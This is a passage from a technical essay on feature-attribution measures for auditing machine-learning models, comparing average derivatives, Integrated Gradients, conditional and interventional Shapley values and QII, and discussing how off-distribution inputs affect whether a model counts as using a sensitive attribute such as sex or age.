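Because of these choices, the axioms guarantee only that the measure is faithful to the distribution the analyst picks, even if that distribution resembles no real population.

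### Influence inside the network

A neural network computes its output in layers, so an analyst can cut it in two. Let h turn a record x into the values z of the units at some layer, and let g turn those values into the output, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The influence of unit j is

χⱼ(f, P) = ∫ ∂g/∂zⱼ(h(x)) P(x) dx

The average still runs over real records. The analyst feeds each one through h and takes the derivative at the values that result.

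Two further axioms single out this formula. Slice invariance says that a unit's score can't depend on how the analyst divides up the rest of the network, provided the unit's own value and its effect on the output stay the same. The preprocessing axiom connects units to inputs. If a lender deletes the age field and has its model calculate age from the date of birth, the unit that holds the calculated age must have the same influence as the age field had. An auditor who could measure only input fields would have no age field to test.

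In 2018, Leino and colleagues tried the measure on VGG16, a standard image network. For each of five randomly chosen classes, they kept only the most influential units in one layer and switched off the others. The share of chainsaw pictures that the network recognised rose from 14% to 71%, and the share of pelicans from 65% to 95%, with no false alarms. Choosing units by their activity instead gave 21% and 79%. They had tuned the number of units to get the best recognition rate, so the results show that the measure finds units that are sufficient for recognising a class, but don't show that its numbers are correct.

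Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of average to large language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute how the final layer responds to small changes in an earlier layer, average this over 1,000 prompts, and use the result to identify the words that an internal state disposes the model to produce. They explain that the derivative on one prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to voice a concept and how it uses the concept in that context. Averaging over many prompts isolates the general disposition.

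### Integrated Gradients and scores that add up

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for explaining single predictions, averages derivatives along a straight line. The line runs from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Leino and colleagues object that Integrated Gradients may violate distributional faithfulness, because none of its axioms refers to the data. Suppose a model scores loan applicants by age alone and the baseline is 0. The Integrated Gradients score for a 60-year-old is then f(60) − f(0). Take two such models that agree for every age from 18 to 90 and both give this person 0.7, but return 0.2 and 0.6 for age 0. Age scores 0.5 in the first model and 0.1 in the second only because their outputs differ at age 0,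 an age no loan applicant has.

Up to the factor in front, Integrated Gradients is the average derivative with the line from the baseline to the input as the distribution of interest. It is faithful to that distribution, which comes from geometry rather than data. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar worry about Shapley values, which they speculated might produce artefacts by mixing entries from the baseline and the input into combinations unlike anything in the training data.

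In return, Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, the counterpart of the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. The scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a check that the accounting is comprehensive, and find it clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a number, as with an insurance premium. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

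In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extended completeness to internal units and used it to criticize the measure of Leino and colleagues. In their example, a network computes y = −x and then outputs y, so the output goes from 0 to −1 when x goes from 0 to 1. Although y is the only unit in its layer, Leino and colleagues' measure gives it an influence of +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this disagreement in sign "highly undesirable". Their own measure, conductance, gives −1.

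Leino and colleagues replied that they found this position "difficult to get behind". They distinguish attribution, which divides up an output, from influence, which describes how sensitive the output is to a change. In the example, raising y by one unit would raise the output by one, so its influence is +1. But y fell by one, and that fall accounts for the entire change of −1 in the output. Along the straight line, conductance integrates ∂f/∂y times the rate at which y changes, while influence integrates ∂f/∂y alone. They also cite Philip Straffin's work on voting power, in which one index adds up to the total and another doesn't, and the better choice depends on how independent the voters are.

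The reply seems right for an auditor concerned with a single input, who needs neither completeness nor efficiency. In a 2018 experiment on 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues did find that conductance predicted the effect of switching a unit off better than influence did, with a correlation of 0.79 for conductance and 0.487 for influence. However, switching a unit off removes its whole contribution, so the experiment tests attribution.

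A harder objection concerns flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Its derivative at x = 2 is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0. Leino and colleagues answer that an analyst who cares about a particular baseline has to build it into the distribution of interest. The analyst can do this, but must then average over values between the baseline and the data, which no real person may have.

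### Steps that leave the data

Distributional marginality restricts the records at which the analyst takes derivatives. But each derivative compares the model's output for a record with its output for a nearby record that differs in one input, and that nearby record may not occur in the data distribution.

Suppose that two inputs are always equal, x₁ = x₂. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then give the same output for every record that can occur, as does f = 3x₁ − 2x₂. To find the influence of x₁ at the record (40, 40), the analyst compares it with something like (40.1, 40), which never occurs. The results differ widely:

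| Model | Output when both inputs are 40 | Influence of x₁ | Influence of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 40 | 3 | −2 |

This doesn't contradict the axiom, which requires equal scores only when the derivatives agree, and here they don't. But the measure isn't faithful to the data as most readers would understand the phrase, because it can assign different scores for the use of age to two models that give the same output for every possible applicant.

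*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) sets a stronger requirement, that models get identical scores if they agree wherever data occur. The paper tests it on a series in which the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first. The original model uses only the second value, and the altered model adds a term that is zero on all the data. Plain derivatives gave the first value an influence of 0 in the original model and 0.25 in the altered one. Integrated Gradients gave it 0 and 0.20.

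No measure can satisfy both this stronger requirement and linear agreement when x₁ = x₂. Linear agreement gives x₁ an influence of 1 in the model f = x₁ and 0 in the model f = x₂, while the stronger requirement makes the two scores equal. The paper also requires an input to score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. When x₁ = x₂, each input determines the other, so both would score zero even though the output varies.

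Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version of the problem. If the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of possible inputs, a function's derivatives at right angles to the surface can take any values without changing the function's values on the surface. They propose keeping only the part of the derivative that points along the surface. When x₁ = x₂, this gives ½ to each input in all three models in the table, so the stronger requirement holds.

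The drawback is that x₁ now scores ½ in a model that ignores it. If x₁ were a sensitive input, the projected measure would indicate that the model partly relies on it, even though the model's output is only correlated with it. If "use" means causal dependence, f = x₁ and f = x₂ use different inputs, and only points where x₁ ≠ x₂ can reveal the difference. The plain derivative gives the right answer under that definition because it measures the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed, which means leaving the data distribution.

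Projection can also discard useful information. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, split the averaged derivatives of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues into a part along the data and a part at right angles to it. They prove that, under certain conditions, behaviour on the data doesn't determine the second part. But in the three language models they tested, that part contained much of the information that makes the method work, and removing it made the results substantially worse. They think training shapes this part indirectly, through the networks' limited capacity and a bias towards simple functions. So a derivative off the data may be informative about a trained model, even though the data don't guarantee that it is.

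Real inputs are rarely exactly equal, and in theory any independent variation helps. If the data fill a region with no gaps, a small enough step from a typical record stays inside it, and two smooth models that agree on the data have the same derivatives there. In practice, the variation may help only slightly. For example, if x₁ and x₂ never differ by more than 0.01, neither do the outputs of f = x₁ and f = x₂, but the influence of x₁ is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

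### Inputs and models without derivatives

The entry for sex usually takes one of two values, and race one of a few. An analyst can code "woman" as 0 and "man" as 1 and compute the derivative of a neural network's output with respect to that entry, but the result then depends on how the network treats values such as 0.01, which nobody has. The models f = s and f = s² both give every woman 0 and every man 1. The derivative is 1 for everybody in the first model, while in the second it is 0 for women and 2 for men. If 80% of the population are women, the influence of sex, measured as the average derivative, is 1 in the first model and 0.4 in the second, although switching the entry changes the score by 1 in both.

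The same problem arises for every input in many models. A score built from decision trees, like Rotterdam's, is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so its derivative is zero for almost everyone. The derivative of a yes-or-no decision is also zero for almost everyone. A rule that rejects every applicant aged 55 or older would score zero for age unless an applicant was exactly 55.

The obvious remedy is to use a finite change. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend abandoning derivatives for non-linear models and reporting the difference in output after a step of a chosen size. For a category, the step is a switch from one value to another. If y stands for all the other inputs, the effect of switching "woman" to "man" is

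Δ(y) = f(man, y) − f(woman, y)

The three axioms still make sense when Δ replaces the derivative, and the point-mass proof works as before. The average of Δ over the population is the only measure that satisfies the axioms.

Finite steps carry a greater risk of producing inputs outside the data distribution, as Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge. *fmeffects* (2023), which presents software for such calculations, gives an example using bicycle rentals. Changing the weather to "rain" on each of 710 dry days lowers predicted rentals by an average of 803 a day. The paper warns that switching categories may force a model to extrapolate, since each altered record keeps the dry day's values for every other feature.

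The whole measured influence of a sensitive input can depend on records that never occur in the data. Suppose an insurer's model ignores sex unless the applicant is pregnant. It then gives a risk score of 0.2 if the entry for sex is "woman" and 0.9 if it is "man". Pregnant women make up 4% of applicants, and no record combines "pregnant" with "man". The average of Δ, the change in score when the entry for sex is switched, is 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028, and all of it comes from the model's scores for pregnant men. The analyst can leave out people whose switched records never occur, but then the measure no longer covers pregnant women, and the measured influence of sex is zero.

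## Conditioning on what is observed

With a conditional measure, the analyst measures how the entry "pregnant" affects the risk score by averaging the scores of the real applicants who are pregnant. They are all women, so the average is 0.2. The analyst never has to run the insurer's model on a pregnant man, so its score of 0.9 for pregnant men doesn't affect the result.

The case for this approach is that a model should be judged on combinations of inputs that occur. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, consider an observer who knows only some of a person's entries. The guess at the model's output that minimizes expected squared error is the average output over people who share those entries. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, warn that when inputs are strongly correlated, shuffling one of them makes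 the model extrapolate to regions with little or no data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem".

### Two value functions

To compute Shapley values for one person's record x, the analyst needs a number v(S) for every set S of inputs. Here, as in SHAP, v(S) is the output to expect when only the inputs in S are known. If X is a random record from the population, the two candidates are:

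Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version averages the model's output over only the people whose entries in S match this person's. The interventional version averages the output over everybody, after replacing their entries in S with this person's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two agree in general only when the inputs are independent.

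An example adapted from Janzing and colleagues shows how far apart they can be. Age and income each take the value 0 or 1. They are always equal, and half the population has each value. The model outputs income and ignores age. For a person with both equal to 1, the values are:

| Known inputs | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| age | 1 | 0.5 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
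| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for age differs. Everyone with age 1 also has income 1, so the average output among them is 1. If the analyst instead writes age 1 into every record, half the incomes are still 0 and the average output stays at 0.5.

Averaging over the two possible orders gives the Shapley values:

| Input | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Age | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 | ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0 |
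| Income | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 |

Each column adds up to 0.5, the difference between this person's output and the average. For a person with both inputs equal to 0, every score has the opposite sign.

Suppose the lender switches to a model that outputs age and ignores income. The interventional scores swap, but the conditional scores stay at 0.25 each. Frye and colleagues point out that any two models that agree wherever data occur get the same conditional scores, because the calculation doesn't involve their behaviour anywhere else. Conditional Shapley values therefore meet the strict form of distributional faithfulness that the average derivative fails, but they can't show which of the two inputs the lender's model uses.

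### What the experiments support

Aas and colleagues tested several ways of estimating conditional values in simulations. With three correlated inputs and a linear model, all their methods were more accurate than assuming independence once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They treated the exact conditional values as the truth, so the simulations show that their estimates are accurate but can't show that conditional values are the right target.

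The choice can matter a great deal in practice. One study examined a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the group of inputs that raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional scores lowered it the most according to the scores that assumed independence.

Frye and colleagues tried to build a case with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 correlated inputs each and made 1% of the points outliers by breaking the link between the first five inputs and the rest. They then trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five inputs got the five highest scores. Interventional scores failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, while conditional scores failed far less often. This is good evidence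 about which scores better identify what is odd about a data point, but weaker evidence about which better measure how much the model uses each input. The broken link involves both groups of inputs, so the model may well rely on the other fifteen too.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly what conditional scores measure. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no inputs about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs and calculated how much accuracy each input added on average. The original forest's conditional scores matched these gains. The theoretical reason is that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the known inputs, which doesn't depend on the model.

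### Credit for an unused input

In the age and income example, the conditional score for age is 0.25 although the model ignores age. Janzing and colleagues consider this a flaw, and credit the observation to Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an axiom, called Dummy, that rules it out:

if f(xᵢ, y) = f(xᵢ′, y) for all values xᵢ and xᵢ′ and every setting y of the other inputs, then φᵢ = 0

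Dummy's condition holds exactly when an input has no influence under the yes-or-no definition that Datta and colleagues gave in 2017. Dummy is therefore a minimal test for a measure of use, because any non-zero score from a measure that satisfies it proves that the model uses the input. Interventional Shapley values pass this test, but conditional Shapley values do not.

This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, Janzing and colleagues explain, because his axiom giving zero to a player who contributes nothing applies to v, whereas Dummy applies to f. Age contributes nothing to f, but under the conditional v, learning someone's age raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The conditional value function that Aas and colleagues favour allows a non-zero score for an input without influence, although they write that such a score "would be very odd".

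*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) responds by weakening the axiom so that it requires a zero score only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data varies with the input. The density of the age and income data varies with age, so the weaker axiom allows a score of 0.25. However, a non-zero score no longer proves that the model uses the input, because the score may be non-zero when only the density varies with it.

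Sparse data make the problem worse, as Sundararajan and Najmi also found. Suppose a dataset has three inputs and each person's value for each input is unique, like an exact date of birth. If the analyst conditions by looking for matching rows, knowing any one input leaves only that person's record, so v(S) equals the model's output for every S except the empty set. Each input then gets exactly a third of the credit, whatever the model does. To avoid this, the analyst needs a second model that predicts either the missing inputs or the average output from the known inputs. Frye and colleagues trained neural networks for both purposes. An error in the second model can change an input's measured influence even though the model under audit hasn't changed.

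One kind of conditional measure does satisfy Dummy. Hooker and Mentch's alternatives include a score that redraws one input from its distribution given all the others, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also propose a conditional measure in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. As with QII, an input that the model ignores scores zero. But in the age and income data, a conditional redraw always returns the original value, so income also scores zero, even though it determines the output. Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model, the score is proportional to the squared weight times the variance that remains in the input once the others are known. Sex could therefore have a large weight in a model and still score close to zero if the other fields nearly determine it.

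### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is right in general. They describe interventional scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data, and illustrate each with an application.

For the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and, in that order, set up to ten of them to the population average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional Shapley values, so that ranking is the better one for an applicant who wants to know what to change. This result was close to guaranteed, though, because in a linear model an input's interventional Shapley value is the change in output from setting that input to its average.

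Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. Conditional scores spread credit among correlated genes, which is useful to a biologist who is searching for causes and doesn't care which gene the lasso happened to pick. Chen and colleagues found that interventional scores also spread the credit when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes.

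They also showed that a field can get credit even if it isn't in the model. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the conditional calculation, it got a share of the credit and the inputs' shares fell. They suggest that an auditor could detect bias by scoring a sensitive attribute the developer left out, but concede that a simple analysis of correlations would also work.

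### What this means for a sensitive input

The moving company example shows what happens when an auditor reports conditional scores as a measure of how much a model uses a sensitive input. The single-bar program rejects a woman who can lift 30 kg, while the two-bar program hires her.

| Program | Conditional score for sex | Interventional score for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Single bar (ignores sex) | −0.10 | 0 |
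| Two bars (uses sex) | +0.17 | +0.30 |

The single-bar program hires 40% of all applicants but 20% of women, so learning that the applicant is a woman lowers her expected outcome by 0.20. If the analyst already knows how much she can lift, learning her sex doesn't change the expected outcome. The average of these two changes is −0.10. On this measure, her sex accounts for a quarter of the gap between her outcome and the average outcome, although the program never reads that field.

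The two-bar program hires 60% of each sex, so learning her sex first doesn't change the expected outcome. Learning it after her lifting band raises the expected outcome from 0.67 to 1, because the program hires only the 20 women among the 30 people in that band. The conditional score is the average of these two changes, 0.17. The interventional score averages the changes from writing "woman" into every record. This raises the hiring rate from 0.60 to 0.70 on its own, and from 0.50 to 1 when her lifting band is already written into every record, so the score is 0.30.

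Frye and colleagues think the interventional score of zero is the misleading one. They trained a neural network to predict income from the adult census data, then trained it further with a penalty whenever switching a person's sex changed the output. The new network agreed with the old one on more than 98.5% of cases and was equally accurate. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but its conditional score was similar to the old network's. They conclude that interventional scores can hide a dependence on sex, and that two models that behave alike on the data have the same bias.

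If "use" means causal dependence, the zero is correct, because the penalty removed the network's response to the sex field. Its decisions may still favour men, but an auditor can measure that directly, without Shapley values. Agreement on 98.5% of cases does not show that the new network found a substitute for sex, because the original network may have depended little on sex to begin with. The classifiers that Datta and colleagues trained on the same census data in 2016 used sex only modestly.

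Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. That seems clearly right for an auditor who asks whether a program uses sex. A non-zero conditional score shows that sex carries information about the decisions, but sex can have such a score even if the program doesn't read the field.

### Newer axioms and confidence intervals

Work since 2025 has mostly made the two questions more precise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. An auditor who asks how much a model uses an input has already chosen the Dummy axiom, which narrows the choice.

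Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, criticise conditional Shapley values even as a description of the data. They propose a "minimal axiom", under which an input has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once the other inputs are known. In their simulation, two inputs had a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depended on only one of them, but the conditional Shapley method still gave importance to the other. They assume that no input is an exact function of the others, which excludes the age and income data.

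Their axiom is about the outcome in the world, so it also doesn't test whether a model uses an input. Suppose sex doesn't help predict how well movers do the job once their strength is known. The axiom then gives sex zero importance, but a company could still run the two-bar program. In *xplainfi*, a software package for importance measures, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three possible targets: one fitted model, the procedure that produces such models, and the process that generates the data. An audit of a deployed system concerns the fitted model.

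Burk and colleagues left out confidence intervals for one family of Shapley scores because nobody knew how often such intervals contained the true value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) supplies intervals for the conditional version. Positive and negative scores would cancel in an average over people, so the method scores each input by how much knowing it reduces the squared error in guessing the model's output.

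One of the simulations uses the model f = 2x₁ + x₃, with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and an unused input x₂. All inputs have a variance of 1, so x₁ contributes 4 to the variance of the output. Knowing x₂ alone explains 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of that, and knowing it after x₁ explains 0, so its conditional importance is the average of these, 1.28. Its interventional importance is zero. In 60 runs with 500 records each, the conditional method found x₂ statistically significant every time. The interventional method did so 5% of the time, which is the expected rate of false alarms.

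Gnasso says that the two methods estimate different quantities, and that the conditional one is appropriate for finding which inputs carry information about the prediction. Gnasso also calls the result a valid statement of "model-internal feature use", but the paper's own simulation contradicts this. If x₂ were race, an auditor could report a highly significant result for a model that ignores race, and more data would only make the result more significant.

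The intervals are also least reliable for strongly correlated inputs, the case that motivates conditioning. At a correlation of 0.9, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 73% of runs for one correlated input and 68% for the other, and larger samples did not fix this. Gnasso recommends giving such inputs a single score as a group, but a group score doesn't help an auditor if only one of the inputs is sensitive.

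## Whether behaviour on inputs that do not occur counts as use

In the age and income data, every applicant's two entries are equal, so a model that approves people with high incomes and a model that approves older people make the same decision about every real applicant. Yet the average unary QII of age is 0 for the income model and 0.5 for the age model. This difference comes entirely from how the models treat young people with high incomes and old people with low incomes, who do not appear in the data.

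Sen and colleagues built their 2018 paper on an example of this kind and named the problem "covariate shift in causal testing". Training for accuracy settles how a model treats records like those in the data. An intervention also produces other records, and a model can treat those in any way at all without becoming less accurate. Here there are two missing combinations, so four models fit the real applicants perfectly:

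| Model approves | Young, high income | Old, low income | Average unary QII of age | Average unary QII of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high incomes | approve | reject | 0 | 0.5 |
| older people | reject | approve | 0.5 | 0 |
| people with both | reject | reject | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| people with either | approve | approve | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### How much accuracy leaves open

Sen and colleagues proved a general theorem about this freedom. Let X be a real record and X[i] the same record with input i redrawn, and write ι(h) for the average unary QII of that input in a model h. Take any region R of possible records and suppose that

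P(X in R) ≤ ε and P(X[i] in R, X not in R) = γ

Then for every model h there are models h₁ and h₂, each of which disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the real data, such that

ι(h₁) ≥ γ/2 and ι(h₂) ≤ 1 − γ/2

The number ε limits how many real people are in the region R, and so how much accuracy a model could lose by behaving arbitrarily there. The number γ is how often a redraw moves a record from outside R into it. In the age and income data, R consists of the two missing combinations. Nobody is in R, so ε = 0, and half of all redraws of age move a record into it, so γ = 0.5.

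The proof leaves h unchanged outside R and sets the decision for each record inside R by a coin toss. When a redraw moves a record into R, the new decision is a coin toss, so it differs from the old decision half the time. Averaged over all possible sets of tosses, these redraws contribute γ/2 to the influence. The other redraws contribute between 0 and 1 − γ in total. The average influence is therefore between γ/2 and 1 − γ/2. At least one set of tosses gives an influence at or above this average, and at least one gives an influence at or below it. In the table, the average influence of age over the four models is 0.25, which is γ/2.

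The theorem shows only that influences near 0 can be raised and influences near 1 lowered, which is weaker than it looks. Sen and colleagues call an influence measure "unconstrained" when h₁ and h₂ exist, and explain this as meaning that a high influence can be reduced and a low one raised. But γ is at most 1, so γ/2 is at most one half and 1 − γ/2 is at least one half. A single model with an influence of one half can therefore serve as both h₁ and h₂. So can h itself if its influence already lies between the two bounds, and in that case the theorem doesn't show whether its influence could have been different. For a field with two values, such as sex, average unary QII can't exceed 0.5 anyway, so every model trivially satisfies the second half of the theorem.

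In cases like the age and income data, choosing the decisions in R instead of tossing coins gives a stronger conclusion. Suppose R contains exactly the combinations that never occur, and h gives the same decision to real people who match on everything except input i. The influence of input i is then exactly 0 if each record in R gets the same decision as the real people who match it on the other inputs, and γ if each gets the opposite decision. This gives the full range from 0 to 0.5 in the table, whereas the theorem guarantees only that some model reaches 0.25.

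Sen and colleagues' second theorem works in the other direction. If two models h and h′ disagree on at most a share ε₁ of real records and a share ε₂ of redrawn ones, then

|ι(h) − ι(h′)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

The bound holds because, when a redraw changes only one model's decision, the models must disagree about the original record or the altered one. If they agreed about both, the redraw would change both decisions or neither. The chance of changing only one decision is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the influences can't differ by more than that. The income model and the age model disagree on no real applicants and on half of the redrawn ones, so the bound is 0.5, which is also the actual difference.

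An auditor can apply the second theorem without retraining a model. Two models that agree on all real data can disagree only on redraws that fall outside the data, so their influences differ by at most the share of such redraws. The auditor can estimate that share by redrawing the input and counting the implausible records, without running any model. In the earlier insurer example, pregnant women are 4% of applicants. If half of the applicants are men, redrawing sex produces a pregnant man 2% of the time, so at most 0.02 of a measured influence of 0.15 for sex could come from pregnant men.

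Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that no such ceiling exists for models that output a score instead of a decision. In one of their examples, two inputs are equal apart from independent noise with standard deviation δ, and the model is f = (x₁ − x₂)/√δ. With δ = 0.01, the output has a variance of only 0.02 over real records, but the interventional Shapley value of x₁ is x₁/√δ, which has a variance of about 100. As δ shrinks, the output approaches a constant while the Shapley values grow without limit.

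Training does produce models that differ in this way. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared collections of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one found. In a collection of decision trees, most gave an input about prior offences an importance close to 0 or close to 1, while in a collection that mixed several types of model, most values were between 0.25 and 0.6. Near-optimal models also make different predictions for some real records, so behaviour outside the data explains only part of the spread. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) concludes that whoever picks the model to report also picks the explanation, without losing accuracy.

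### Extrapolation and what it is an error about

The objection to counting a model's behaviour on inputs that do not occur is that this behaviour may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it "extrapolation, not interpretation". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that a model has learned little about regions where it never saw an example. Its predictions there may be irrelevant to a real person's case, yet they affect the importance scores computed for that person.

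Most of the evidence concerns permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The analyst shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. This is the same intervention as in QII, with the error as the quantity of interest. Hooker and Mentch tested it on simulated data with ten inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs all had a weight of 1, but the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 records ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked all the inputs correctly, so the distortion needs both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

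They also showed how this happens by training a random forest on 200 generated points. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed x₁. But no training points combined a high x₁ with a low x₂. For such records, some trees extended their predictions from the nearest points where both inputs were high, and others from the nearest points where both were low. The forest's predictions therefore also changed with x₂ in the empty corners, and shuffling x₂ moved many records there.

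Hooker and Mentch judge the resulting scores misleading because they compare the scores with the equation that generated the data. That comparison suits a scientist studying the world, but an auditor is studying the forest, which does respond to x₂ in those corners. The experiment therefore shows that a model may use an input by accident where it had no training data to guide it. It doesn't show that permutation importance misreports what a model uses.

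The same ambiguity affects attempts to diagnose the problem. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has biased a permutation score. In its simulations, correlated inputs scored much higher when shuffled freely than when shuffled conditionally on the other inputs, while independent inputs scored about the same either way. The paper takes the gap for correlated inputs as a sign of inflation. But a gap alone doesn't show inflation, because conditional shuffling still gives correlated inputs lower scores with a linear model, where free shuffling ranks the inputs correctly.

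The lender's age model uses age in the causal sense that Janzing and colleagues defend, and the only reason it has never treated a young high earner badly is that none has applied. Populations also change, and if the lender starts advertising to young software engineers, the age model will reject them and the income model won't. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) warn that a score tied to the present correlation is especially misleading if that correlation could later be broken.

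This reason doesn't extend to every off-distribution input. A young person with a high income is missing from the data but could apply tomorrow, whereas the insurer may never receive a record that combines "pregnant" with "man". The model's response to that record proves that the function uses sex, but it may never affect anybody. An auditor can separate the two kinds of evidence by splitting the score into changed decisions on redraws that give a plausible record and changed decisions on redraws that don't. For the age model the split is 0 and 0.5, so the entire score comes from applicants the lender has never seen. A large second part is a warning that the audit may be unreliable, because odd behaviour on unnatural test inputs can distort the score.

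### Labelling the missing cases

If accuracy does not determine a model's influences because the data have gaps, one remedy is to fill the gaps. Sen and colleagues do this with a method they call counterfactual active learning. The developer trains a model and measures the influence of every input. An auditor who knows the law or the subject picks an input whose influence looks suspicious. The developer then samples a batch of training records, replaces that input's value in each with a newly drawn one, and asks an expert what the right decision would be for each altered record. The developer adds these labelled records to the training data and retrains the model. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the influences stop changing.

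This should work because the second theorem shows that if a model agrees with the expert on both the real and the altered records, the inputs must have nearly the same influence on the model as on the expert's decisions.

Sen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets: the adult and arrests data from the 2016 experiments, and loans from LendingClub, where the task was to predict which loans the lender would write off. In place of a human expert, they used a reference model trained on a full dataset and treated its decisions as correct. To create a gap in the data, they fitted a short decision tree to random labels and deleted every record that satisfied the resulting arbitrary rule. They trained a second model on part of what was left and tried to bring its influences back to those of the reference model, in 20 rounds of 200 new records each. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

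The choice of new records made a large difference. When the method always redrew the input whose influence was furthest from the reference model's, the influences converged towards the right values. Choosing inputs at random also worked, but more slowly. On the arrests data, which has only six inputs, the two strategies did about equally well. Adding the same number of ordinary records from the incomplete data had no significant effect on the influences. The extra training didn't reduce accuracy on the incomplete data, and it improved accuracy on the full data, including on the kinds of people whose records had been deleted. These results are for logistic regression, but decision trees and random forests showed a similar trend.

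The comparison with ordinary records is the most informative result because it shows that more data of the same kind doesn't help. The convergence is less surprising, because the reference model could immediately label any record, however strange. The faster strategy also required the true influences in advance, which no auditor has.

A real lender would need someone who can label the altered records correctly. For the young applicant with a high income, that means knowing whether such a person would repay, which the lender can't learn from past loans. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller "might need to perform real experiments" for records far from the data. The lender could make some of those loans and wait to see whether they are repaid. This is slow and costly, and it works only for combinations that exist somewhere, so an insurer couldn't use it to find out how often pregnant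 men make claims.

For a sensitive input, the label can instead express a policy. If age should not matter, the developer can give each altered record the same label as the original, without any facts about repayment. This pushes the influence of age towards zero, much as Frye and colleagues' penalty did for sex. But a developer who wants no influence can remove the field. Labelling is more useful for an input that should have some influence, such as income, and those labels have to be true.

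### Keeping altered records plausible

The other remedy leaves the model alone and restricts the intervention to records that could plausibly occur. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, draw the missing inputs independently, as in the interventional version, but discard every draw that falls outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) in Z]

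The analyst might set Z to be the densest region that contains 99.9% of the data, or define it with a classifier trained to distinguish real records from altered ones. Changes to the model outside Z have no effect on the scores, and if two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among the distributions for drawing the missing inputs that give this guarantee, theirs is the closest to the interventional one.

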